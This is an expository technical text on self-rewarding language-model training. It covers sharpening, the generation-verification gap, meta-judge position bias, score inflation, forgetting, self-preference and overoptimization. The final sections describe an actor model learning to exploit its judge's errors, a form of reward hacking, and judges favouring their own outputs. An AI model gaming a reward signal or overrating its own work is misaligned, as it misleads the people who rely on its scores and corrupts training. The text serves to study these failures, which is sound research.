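Noise may have mattered more in the experiment with Llama 2 70B. Yuan and colleagues averaged three judgments per response when they built training pairs, but the many ties in their comparison with human rankings suggest that they used fewer for that comparison, perhaps only one. In the illustrative model, reducing the noise in a single judgment to the level of a three-judgment average adds about 4.5 points, more than the 3.0 points that self-training added.

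### Sharpening

A model can also improve by giving its best answers more often. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this *sharpening*: training moves a model towards the responses that the model itself rewards most. Their theory uses a very simple reward, the logarithm of the probability that the original model $p_0$ gives to the whole response $y$ after prompt $x$. The target is then the most probable response,

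$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

A language model doesn't automatically produce this response, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with "Boil" 60% of the time and with "Six" 40% of the time. After "Boil" it has ten equally likely continuations, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 6%. After "Six" it continues with the same words 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at every step, starts with "Boil" and misses the most likely answer. Finding that answer can be a very hard search problem, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

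Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's most likely answer is also a good one. They sampled up to 50 answers per question from several models and kept the most likely. This was more accurate than taking a single random sample for every combination of model and task, and it beat greedy decoding on at least one task for every model. They then trained some of the models on the selected answers. At the best point in training, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, showed a relative accuracy gain of 19% over its original greedy answers on a set of hard math problems, but less than 2% on grade-school math.

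Training can reinforce only the answers that sampling finds. Huang and colleagues measure this limit with the *coverage coefficient*, the average over prompts of $1/p_0(y^*(x) \mid x)$. They prove that in the worst case, any method that learns by sampling answers and checking their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. If the best answer has a probability of 5%, four samples include it only 19% of the time, and seven include it 30% of the time. Sharpening also stops on its own, because a model that already gives its most likely answer nearly every time has little probability left to shift to that answer.

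In some cases, sampling more answers made the selected one worse. Weak models gave a poor signal, and the most likely answers were sometimes short ones that skipped the reasoning needed to solve the problem. A preference for short answers is a bias in the sense of the illustrative model, and sampling more answers produces more that benefit from it.

A rubric judge's score fits the definition of a self-reward, but Huang and colleagues did not test one. If sharpening also affected the judge's verdicts, the judge would give its most probable score almost every time. Single judgments would be less noisy, but a test that already averages eleven judgments would gain little and could even give worse results. For example, if a judge always gives one response a 4 and gives a slightly better one sometimes a 4 and sometimes a 5, the better response gets a higher average. The two would tie if sharpening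 made the judge give both a 4 every time.

### The gap between checking and answering

Sharpening works only if a model can recognize good answers better than it can write them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage as the *generation-verification gap*. For a model $f$ that writes answers and a model $g$ that checks them,

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

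where $J(f)$ is the average quality of all of $f$'s answers and $J(f_g)$ is the average after $g$'s scores have filtered or reweighted them. In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and, when checking its own answers, accepts 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 correct and 28 wrong answers, so about 66% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of about six points over the original 60%. If it also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, the gap would be zero.

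Song and colleagues ran repeated self-training on grade-school math with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting each answer. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. When the 7-billion-parameter model gave a multiple-choice verdict without written reasoning, the gap disappeared after one round.

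Such a loop tends to stop because the filter runs out of answers to reject. Suppose the model's verdict on a given answer never changes and training reproduces the accepted answers perfectly. The new model then writes only answers that it accepts, so filtering them again changes nothing. Any further improvement requires a change in the judge, random variation in its verdicts, or training that didn't fully reproduce the accepted answers. Improvement in a live judge is therefore very important to self-rewarding training.

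The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of several sampled answers was correct. Over the rounds, this rate rose with few samples but fell with many, so some rare correct answers had disappeared. The researchers suggest the models could not recognize those answers and settled on wrong ones instead.

Part of the first round's gain came from learning to put answers in the required format rather than from recognizing good answers. This is why the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models rose by more than the gap could explain. A judge might also gain from learning to follow its grading format, but only once.

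How much a model gains from filtering its own answers depends heavily on the task. On Natural Questions, a Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. If a model doesn't know a fact, it usually can't check it either. The same model solved only 9% of small Sudoku puzzles, but filtering added 17 percentage points. Smaller models gained almost nothing on Sudoku, although checking a completed puzzle is much easier than solving one.

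When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap was larger with a more capable checker and smaller with a more capable writer, whose mistakes were harder to spot. An improving actor can therefore stop the loop from making progress even if the judge is as good as before. In the illustrative model, with eleven judgments and a bias of 0.6, halving the difference in quality between two responses from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers agreement from 70% to 60%. But the actor's improvement can't explain the measured fall in agreement with people, because that test used the same human-written responses in every round.

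Agreement in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also rose for about two or three rounds, but the match is weak evidence of a common cause. Song and colleagues measured whether filtering improved math answers, not whether a rubric judge agreed with people. A gap of zero would explain a plateau but not a decline. It would also imply that the actor stops improving, but the actor in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* was still winning more comparisons in round 4.

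### Guarantees for a model that rewards its own confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory of sharpening to many rounds. In each round, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. The analysis involves no rubric or written judgment. The update resembles DPO, but it uses the size of the reward difference between responses as well as which one has the higher reward.

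The guarantee requires four conditions:

- The class of models that training can produce includes the ideal solution to the training objective.
- On every prompt and in every round, the model gives its favorite response a probability of at least $c$, which is above zero.
- On every prompt and in every round, the logarithm of the favorite's probability exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma$, also above zero.
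- The training constant $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of response pairs per round.

Let $p_T$ be the model after $T$ rounds and $y_T^*$ the response that $p_T$ itself considers most probable. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the model gives this response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less satisfies

$$\Pr\big[p_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + r^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\right]$$

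Here $r = 1/\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}$, which is below 1, and $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $\kappa_0$ is the seed model's coverage coefficient, which is large if the seed model has low confidence in its answers. Its influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by 5.4 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second. Fu and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of early gains followed by a plateau, but the gains barely slowed.

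The definitions also limit how much repetition can improve the bound. The constant $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, so the seed model gives its most likely response a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt. This means $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first. Any number of rounds after the first can therefore reduce the bound by at most half. If the seed model gives even its most likely responses very low probability, the first term is also large, and more rounds don't shrink it.

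The bound is also weak for long responses. If each token of a 100-token favorite response has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. With 5,000 pairs and $c$ at that level, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is about 2.7 before dividing by $\gamma\delta$. The left side is a share of prompts and can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless $\gamma$ is large.

More importantly for judge drift, the result concerns the model's confidence, and the formula includes neither human preferences nor correct answers. A model that always recommends twelve minutes for a soft yolk with complete certainty meets the guarantee on that prompt, even though that is wrong. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself rather than aiming to fit an outside preference. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics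 Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) similarly defines a model's abilities to solve and to verify by how uncertain it is about its responses, so growing confidence in a wrong answer would count as improvement.

For a rubric judge, the theory suggests at most that self-training can make a model more self-consistent without outside labels. In the illustrative model, this means less noise but not necessarily less bias. Even for noise, the theorem doesn't apply directly, because a rubric judge writes its verdict in answer to a separate prompt, and its scores need not follow the probabilities the model assigns to the responses. A judge could become very consistent while its agreement with people rose, stayed the same or fell.

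### Whether the loop can add information about human preferences

There is a simple argument that a loop without outside labels can't add information about what people prefer. Let $H$ stand for human preferences, $M_0$ for the seed model and $M_t$ for the model after $t$ rounds. If every round uses only the previous model and random sampling, the *data-processing inequality* from information theory gives

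$$I(H; M_t) \le I(H; M_0)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The seed model may know a great deal about human preferences from its earlier training, but self-training can't add to that knowledge. Real loops don't always meet the condition exactly. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, chose when to stop training with the help of Claude 2, which had its own information about human preferences.

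Huang and colleagues reply that self-improvement doesn't need to create information, because a model may contain *hidden knowledge* that is hard to extract. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work. Similarly, a model's weights may determine a better verdict than the one it usually gives. In the illustrative model, averaging raises agreement from 62% to 72% without adding information about people.

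Evidence suggests that judges have knowledge that their verdicts don't reflect. Changing only the grading prompt more than doubled the Llama 2 model's agreement with people, so the worse prompt failed to draw out much of that knowledge. GPT-4 also gave wrong verdicts on math problems that it could solve. A training loop could in principle use a model's own solutions to correct such verdicts.

Both arguments can be right. The outcome depends on how much the seed model has learned about human preferences that its verdicts don't yet reflect. If it has learned the right boiling time but scores a wrong answer highly because it is tidy, self-training might correct the verdict. If it has wrongly learned that twelve minutes gives a soft yolk, its own judgments will only confirm the mistake. Human preferences probably involve both kinds of case, since some depend on reasoning the model can do and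 others on facts about people's tastes that it may never have learned. None of these studies measured the proportion of each for a rubric judge.

The data-processing inequality also allows information to be lost. A round of training can erase some of the seed model's information about human preferences, and further rounds of self-training can't bring it back.

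## How training changes the judge

The shrinking gap between checking and answering can explain a plateau, but not a judge that gets worse. If the measured fall in agreement isn't due to chance, training must have changed the model's weights in a way that harmed the judge. Developers may train the judge directly, on judgments the model itself graded, or train only the actor, which also changes the judge because the two share weights. The meta-rewarding model had direct judge training only in rounds 1 and 2, and the self-rewarding baseline never had it.

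### How the meta-judge trains the judge

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the meta-judge supplied the pairs of judgments for training the judge in six steps:

1. The judge has already scored each response to a prompt eleven times. The response whose scores vary most goes to the meta-judge, because the judge seems least certain about it.
2. The meta-judge compares every two of the eleven judgments. Its prompt contains the user's question, the response, the rubric and both judgments, and it explains its reasoning before naming a winner.
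3. It makes each comparison twice, with the judgments in swapped order. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, so one prompt can take 110 comparisons.
4. A win counts for less if it comes from the position that wins more often.
5. An Elo calculation, like the one behind chess ratings, converts the wins into a rating for each judgment.
6. The highest-rated judgment becomes the preferred one of a pair and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one. DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the actor's.

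For step 4, let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the numbers of wins by first-placed and second-placed judgments. The weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{W_2}{W_1+W_2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{W_1}{W_1+W_2}$$

The total $B_{mn}$ gains $w_1$ if judgment $m$ beats judgment $n$ from first place and $w_2$ if it does so from second place. The ratings $\varepsilon$ are then the values that maximize

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

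where $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. A rating lead of 1 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 73%.

The four egg responses show how this can go wrong. Their scores all vary by the same amount, so the choice among them is random. Suppose C is chosen, the tidy guide that says twelve minutes. Two of C's judgments give it a 5, and the third gives it a 4 because twelve minutes makes a hard yolk. If the meta-judge prefers one of the generous judgments to the critical one whichever comes first, and contradicts itself on the other two comparisons, that generous judgment gets the highest rating and the critical one the lowest. Training then makes the judge less likely to notice the mistake.

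Swapping the order of the two judgments already prevents a fixed preference for one position from deciding a comparison. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment is shown first both times, each gains $w_1$ and they tie. If one judgment wins both times, it gains $w_1 + w_2$, which is always 1. Position bias therefore makes comparisons uninformative more than it makes them wrong. The meta-judge also favored long judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs whose preferred judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in round 1 or 1,000 in round 2.

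### What the meta-judge came to prefer

The meta-judge's preferences changed sharply after one round of training. The table compares the meta-judge that produced the round 1 pairs, before any self-training, with the one that produced the round 2 pairs.

| Share of comparisons won by | Pairs for round 1 | Pairs for round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.04% | 97.68% |
| The first-placed judgment, equal scores | 47.79% | 87.75% |
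| The first-placed judgment, different scores | 41.12% | 56.18% |
| The first-placed judgment, all comparisons | 43.92% | 68.11% |

Preferring the higher score can be correct, since the judge may have underrated the response. But a meta-judge that does so 98% of the time is hardly considering the response.

Position bias made this worse by removing most of the other information. If first-placed judgments win 87.75% of comparisons between equal scores, second-placed ones win at most 12.25%. Each pair is compared in both orders, and a judgment that wins both must win once from second place, so the meta-judge can have reached consistent verdicts on at most 24.5% of these pairs. The overall averages imply that about 38% of round 2 comparisons were between judgments with equal scores. Those comparisons could have taught the judge to reason better, since the judgments differed only in their reasoning,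 but most of them canceled out and left mainly a preference for high scores.

The first step of the algorithm adds to the effect because it picks the response with the most varied scores, where the choice of judgment affects the score most. If the scores for a response range from 2 to 5, a meta-judge that favors high scores will train the judge to give a 5 where it might have given a 2.

The published percentages can't all describe the same set of comparisons. If the higher-scoring judgment won 97.68% of comparisons and each pair appeared in both orders, the first-placed judgment could win at most 52.3% of them, but the table lists 56.18%. Perhaps the researchers calculated the preference for high scores after combining the two orders. Either way, the direction of the change is clear.

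Position bias is common among judges, but its direction varies. In tests of overall quality for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the judges picked whichever response came first in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 5.4%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a set of summaries. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of those cases and the first both times in only one. An example in *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) suggests that the order of the answers can also affect a meta-judge, so a second layer of judging doesn't necessarily help. The meta-judge in the self-training experiment began with a slight preference for second place and ended with a strong preference for first place, so it apparently acquired its first-place bias during training.

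The meta-judge had no training data of its own, however. The training pairs contained responses and judgments, but no comparisons of judgments. The meta-judge changed because it shared its weights with the other two roles. Its new preference may have arisen because training made high-scoring judgments more probable and the model favored text to which it assigned high probability. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it does show that one round of training can greatly change a role that the training data leaves out.

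### Score inflation

The judge's scores rose as the meta-judge came to favor high ones. The researchers had successive judges score seven responses per prompt from the original Llama model, with eleven judgments for each response. The mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. The later actors didn't write any of these responses, so the rise came from the judge becoming more lenient.

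If every score rose by the same amount, the ranking of responses would not change, but scores cannot go above 5. Suppose that a judge gives only 4s and 5s, and that the better of two responses gets a 5 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. If eleven judgments of each response are averaged, the better response has the higher average about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. If the judge then becomes more generous, so that the odds of a 5 rise ninefold for both responses, the better one gets a 5 93% of the time and the worse one 86%. The two averages are now closer together, the share of ties rises from 11% to 25%, and the better response has the higher average only about 71% of the time, again counting ties as half.

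The researchers list the judge's tendency to give high scores among their limitations. This tendency made scores saturate faster and reduced the judge's ability to tell responses apart. The actor's responses also approached the maximum score as training went on, which made further improvement difficult to detect.

*QUEST* (2026), a system that writes research reports, ran into the same ceiling. Its judge first marked each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. The score was close to the maximum about half of the time, so good and poor reports were very hard to separate. The judge then compared each report with one by a stronger model, but the reports nearly always lost, so the scores fell towards zero and again provided little training signal.

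A high pass rate during training doesn't by itself mean that the judge has become lenient. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of image generation, the judge failed 14% of rubric items early in training, 3% when the reward peaked and 19% at the end. The researchers concluded that the same judge had given different verdicts on images of similar quality. But the images were also changing, so the test on the original Llama model's responses is more informative.

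The new scores may also have helped. After the first two rounds of training, the judge often gave fractional scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric calls for whole numbers. The first version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* argued that these scores let the judge distinguish more finely between responses. For example, two good responses that would each have received eleven 5s might now average 4.75 and 4.9. The published version still reports the fractional scores but omits this argument.

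The test on human-written responses gives the argument some support. After round 2, the judge gave both responses the same score in 9% of pairs, about as often as the original Llama model did, even though its scores had moved much closer to the maximum. Fractional scores may be part of the reason there weren't more ties, but they can't be the whole reason, because they had also begun to appear in round 1, when the judge tied 35% of pairs.

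The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that score inflation caused the fall in agreement. The judge agreed with people most after round 2, when its scores were also highest, though the researchers didn't plot scores for later rounds. It had just trained on pairs from the meta-judge, which almost always preferred the higher score. Ties, which inflation should make more common, also contributed little to the decline in round 3. Inflation may have continued in rounds 3 and 4 and lowered agreement somewhat, but agreement also fell in the self-rewarding baseline, which had no meta-judge.

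### Training only the actor

Training the actor can damage the judge through *forgetting*, which happens when training on one task makes a model worse at another that it is no longer trained on. The actor's training objective does not penalize changes that make the judge worse. A related problem is *interference*, which happens when a model is trained on two tasks that need opposite changes to the same weights.

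A small calculation shows how the same process could first help the judge and then harm it. Let $L_A$ be the actor's training loss and $L_J$ a measure of the judge's error, both as functions of the shared weights. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the actor's loss changes the judge's error by approximately

$$\Delta L_J \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_J$$

The gradients $\nabla L_A$ and $\nabla L_J$ point in the directions in which each quantity rises fastest. If they point in similar directions, actor training also improves the judge, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the judge worse. Over a longer distance $d$ in one direction, the curvature of the judge's error matters as well:

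$$\Delta L_J \approx -a\,d + \tfrac12 b\,d^2$$

Here $a$ is the initial benefit per unit of distance, and $b$ measures how quickly that benefit turns into harm. If both are positive, the error falls until $d = a/b$, then rises, returning to its starting value at $d = 2a/b$. If every round moved the weights equally far, a judge that was best after round 2 would return to its starting error after round 4.

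The meta-rewarding judge did end round 4 within 0.2 points of where it had started. But the formula doesn't predict the judge's dip in round 1, and the baseline was already below its starting level in round 3. The calculation makes it plausible that a single cause could produce both a rise and a fall, but it doesn't explain these results.

### Evidence of forgetting and interference

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured forgetting directly in a model that was learning to fix software bugs. The researchers retired some tasks from training by step 350 and tested the model on them again at step 500. The model's reward fell by about ten points on all three collections of retired tasks, and the share of tasks it solved on all four attempts fell from about 87% to about 70%. The usual training statistics didn't show this decline because they covered only the tasks still in use.

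Part of the loss came from the form of the output. On one collection, attempts that ended early because of an invalid format or excessive length rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. Each earned a reward of −1, compared with about 0.95 for a typical earlier attempt, so the 25 additional failures account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. A judge could get worse in the same way if it stopped following the rubric's format or wrote its reasoning less carefully, even if it could still identify the better response. Brief practice might restore the format, but lost knowledge would be harder to recover.

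There is also evidence that separate weights help. In *Tool-R0* (2026), one role invents tasks for using software tools and another solves them. The solver's average accuracy was 47.84% with separate weights and 30.42% with shared weights, a drop the researchers attributed to interference and forgetting. Freezing the role that invents tasks lowered accuracy by only 6.19 points. But inventing tasks rewards variety and solving them rewards precision, so these roles may conflict more than answering and judging do.

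*JudgeRLVR* (2026) is closer to self-rewarding training because its model both judges and writes solutions. Training it first to judge and then to write worked better than alternating the two kinds of update. The researchers suspect that the two kinds interfere with each other, although they don't seem to have compared the updates directly. If they are right, interference may have contributed to the dip in round 1 of meta-rewarding training, which combined judging and writing. It would not explain why the judge recovered in round 2, which combined them too.

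Continued training can preserve one of a model's abilities while the rest of the model changes. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studied a system that learns a series of tasks using an internal model of its environment. The system's reward predictor kept training on stored episodes from earlier tasks. On a task that the actor always forgot, the predictor kept between 99% and 106% of its ability to separate success from failure. However, the stored episodes included their real rewards, which a self-rewarding judge doesn't have. Components with fixed weights got worse because the shared parts they depended on kept changing, so freezing a judge requires a complete copy of the model.

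Some evidence does not suggest a conflict between the actor and judge roles. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found a strong correlation across models between the ability to write good responses and the ability to judge them. If this also held for one model over several rounds of training, its judging would tend to improve as its responses did. But models differ in size and earlier training, which could improve both abilities at once, so the correlation does not show that training a model to write better responses would also make it a better judge.

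*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* contains one more piece of evidence for steady forgetting, though it is weak. Training used only single questions, while MT-Bench, a benchmark graded by GPT-4, also includes follow-up questions. The original Llama model scored 7.91 out of 10 on the follow-ups. The self-rewarding baseline scored 7.59 after round 2 and 7.68 after round 4, although its score on first questions ended slightly above the original model's. About half of the loss up to round 2 came before self-training, when the researchers added the judging examples. The meta-rewarding model scored almost the same after round 2, 7.60, but recovered to 7.95 in round 3 without any practice at follow-ups. The evidence is weak because an untrained ability can apparently fall and recover by about this much during self-training.

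### The distribution-shift explanation

The first version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributed the judge's declining agreement with people to a probable *distribution shift*, a difference between the responses a judge learns from and those it is tested on. A judge that learns only from the model's own responses could adapt to the way the model writes and become less reliable on human writing.

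This explanation best fits the first two meta-rewarding rounds, when the judge trained on judgments of model-written responses. It is less clear why the explanation would apply to the later rounds or the baseline, which had no judgments in their training data. There, the shift would have to come from training the actor. Because the model uses the same weights to write and to judge, learning to write in a narrower style would make human responses less familiar to it when it judges them.

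Forgetting the original judging examples can't be the main cause of the decline. These examples used human-written responses, and the model saw none of them again during self-training, but they had raised agreement by only 0.4 points. The meta-rewarding judge lost 3.7 points between rounds 2 and 4, so it lost mostly what it had gained during self-training.

The possible causes predict different results for human-written and model-written responses:

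| Cause | Human-written responses | Model-written responses |
|---|---|---|
| Score inflation | More ties and lower agreement | More ties and lower agreement, especially among good responses |
| General forgetting of how to judge | Lower agreement | Lower agreement |
| Distribution shift | Lower agreement | Steady or higher agreement |

The results fit distribution shift best, because agreement fell on human-written responses but rose on the model-written pairs that each judge selected. General forgetting would have lowered agreement on both. Agreement on the fixed set of model-written pairs showed no clear trend, so a small amount of forgetting remains possible.

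Distribution shift has two problems as an explanation, apart from the fact that the labels came from different sources. First, it doesn't explain why agreement on human-written responses rose before it fell, so another mechanism, such as better instruction following, would have to account for the rise. Second, if distribution shift caused the decline, agreement should keep falling as the actor moves further from human writing. In round 4, agreement hardly fell in the meta-rewarding series and rose slightly in the baseline, but both changes are small enough that a slow decline could still be continuing.

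If the explanation is correct, the measured fall matters less for the training loop than it seems to, because the judge never has to rank human writing there. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues more generally that accuracy on an outside benchmark may be misleading, since training uses a reward model only on the current model's outputs. The fall would be a greater concern for people who want to use the trained judge to grade human work or other models' work.

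### Self-preference

A related bias is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favor its own responses or ones that resemble them. It is difficult to measure because a strong model's responses may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared a model's verdicts on its own responses with a reference, the combined verdict of three other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the reference agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

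Let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality between the judge's own response and a competitor's, and $b$ the amount by which the judge overrates its own. The measure of self-preference is the average over prompts of

$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

or the win rate that the judge gives itself minus the one that it deserves. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. That looks like self-preference, but the reference gave it 54.5%.

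Style accounted for much of the bias in this study. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the responses in one attractive style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. Self-preference also depended on training data. Llama and Qwen models trained on the same public conversations had self-preference of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained on different data.

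Self-preference isn't universal among recent models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on responses to 100 prompts. Two stronger judges scored every response out of 10, and the researchers paired each model's response with others scored within a quarter of a point of it. They counted how often the model chose its own response in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated response in both orders when neither was its own. The results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three showed no significant difference.

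The subtraction doesn't appear to remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. Their baseline counts each pair of outside responses twice, with each response once as the designated one, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that likes long responses and also writes them would still appear to favor itself. This matters less for judge drift, because a preference for the model's own style could mislead the judge whether or not the model recognizes its own work.

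Self-preference could leave the training pairs unchanged, because the same model writes all the responses to a prompt. Their order changes only if the judge overrates responses typical of the model more than it overrates unusual ones. In the model of bias and noise, this uneven overrating would increase the differences in bias between responses. The same would apply to a test set of human-written responses, because some resemble the model's style more closely than others.

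Self-training could plausibly strengthen self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarizes earlier research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. DPO makes preferred responses more probable, so a judge that rewards predictability would favor similar responses even more in the next round, even if their quality hadn't changed.

The evidence from ordinary training doesn't support this, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared a model before and after training on its own judgments. Chen and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were no more biased towards themselves than their base models. In one comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had a self-preference of 25.6 points, against 0.2 for the instruction-trained version. But developers train models to follow instructions using many kinds of data,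 including human preferences, and the base model was a much weaker judge that needed examples in its prompt to produce a verdict at all.

Tracking self-preference over rounds would also require a measure that doesn't change merely because the actor improves. If a model and its competitor are equally good ($\delta = 0$), a bias of 0.4 raises the model's win rate by about 10 points. If the model is much better ($\delta = 2$), the same bias adds less than 4 points, so self-preference would seem to decline as the actor improved. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids part of this problem by comparing the rank a response receives from the model that wrote it with the ranks outside judges give the same response. For judge drift, researchers could have the seed model and the round 4 model rank the same mixture of responses from both. If self-preference had grown,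 the round 4 judge would rank the round 4 responses higher than the seed judge did, by more than people's rankings justify.

### The missing experiment

In the test suggested earlier, judge training continues in one copy of the model and stops in another. Adding a third, frozen judge and collecting new human labels in every round would make the test more informative.

The closest existing comparison is in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studied a small language model that learns from its user over 14 days. With the true reward as the judge, the model averaged 63 on an exam at the end. When it judged itself, it averaged 55 on day 7 but only 27 on day 14. Scores on day 14 varied widely between runs, but every self-judged run that lasted to day 14 scored lower than it had on day 7. Because the exam measured the actor, it can't show whether the judge got worse or was poor from the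 start.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracked the accuracy of a frozen judge but had no live judge for comparison.

A combined experiment could start with three copies of the meta-rewarding model after round 2. All three would continue to train their actors:

- **Continued:** the meta-judge goes on supplying pairs of judgments for training.
- **Stopped:** only the actor's pairs remain, as in the original rounds 3 and 4.
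- **Frozen:** a fixed copy of the round 2 model does all the judging.

After each round, every judge would score three sets of responses that people had ranked. The first would come from human writers, the second from the seed model and the third from the current actors. The first two sets stay the same, so people need to rank them only once, but the third needs new rankings each round. Every judge should score all three actors' responses, because the actors will diverge and some will write responses that are harder to judge.

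The frozen judge's agreement can't change on the two fixed sets. If the stopped judge's agreement fell but the continued judge's didn't, the lack of judge training would be the likely cause. If the continued judge's agreement fell furthest, the self-graded judgments would be the more likely cause. If both live judges got worse on human writing but not on the seed model's responses, that would support distribution shift, this time with human labels on both sets. On the current actors' responses, a fall in the frozen judge's agreement would show that the responses had become harder to judge, and the gap between the frozen judge's agreement and a live judge's would show how much the live judge had changed.

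The test would need to be larger than the original one. If two judges disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the difference in their agreement with people has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ on $n$ independent pairs. Reducing that error to one percentage point would take 2,500 pairs, each from a different prompt. The two fixed sets would need 5,000 human comparisons, and the current responses of three actors over two rounds would need another 15,000. Repeating the training three times, to account for random variation between runs, would bring the total to 50,000.

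## How the actor learns to exploit the judge

As Zhou's math experiment showed, a frozen judge can make more mistakes because the responses it grades have changed. Selecting the highest-scoring responses favors those the judge overrates. Training on them makes the actor write more like them, so the next round's candidates contain more of what misled the judge. As the actor improves, its responses may also differ less in real quality, so the judge's errors would decide more of the pairs. This is the strongest form of the reward-hacking explanation, and it doesn't require any damage to the judge.

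### Selecting high scores also selects errors

Suppose the actor writes seven responses to a prompt. Their quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors follow an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+0.5625}$, or 1.25. The highest of seven scores is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.69 points here. Quality accounts for 1/1.5625 of the variance, or 64%, so on average 64% of the winner's lead over the mean comes from quality and 36% from error.

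| | Quality SD 1 | Quality SD 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead in score | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| Part due to quality | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| Part due to the judge's error | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The judge's errors average zero over all responses, but it usually overrates the winner and underrates the lowest-scoring response. In the right-hand column, the responses have become more alike in quality while the judge has stayed the same, so error now makes up more than two thirds of the winner's lead.

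The harmful errors are those tied to a feature that the actor can reproduce on any prompt, such as length or a confident tone.

In this example, quality still rises every time, but by less than the scores indicate. Quality can fall only if the judge keeps rewarding something that has stopped helping. Suppose a response of $L$ hundred words has a real value of $4L - L^2$, but the judge scores it as $4L - L^2/2$.

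| Words | Real value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 6 |
| 300 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 0 | 8 |

An actor that starts with 100-word responses improves at first, then gets worse while its scores keep rising. The judge applies the same formula throughout and ranks responses of 100 and 200 words correctly, but it ranks those of 200, 300 and 400 words in reverse order.

### The overoptimization curve

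Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling (drawing $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score), and checked the results with the gold model.

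The results depend on how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this as the average of $g(y)$, the log ratio in the DPO formula, over responses from the optimized model. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score gained is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

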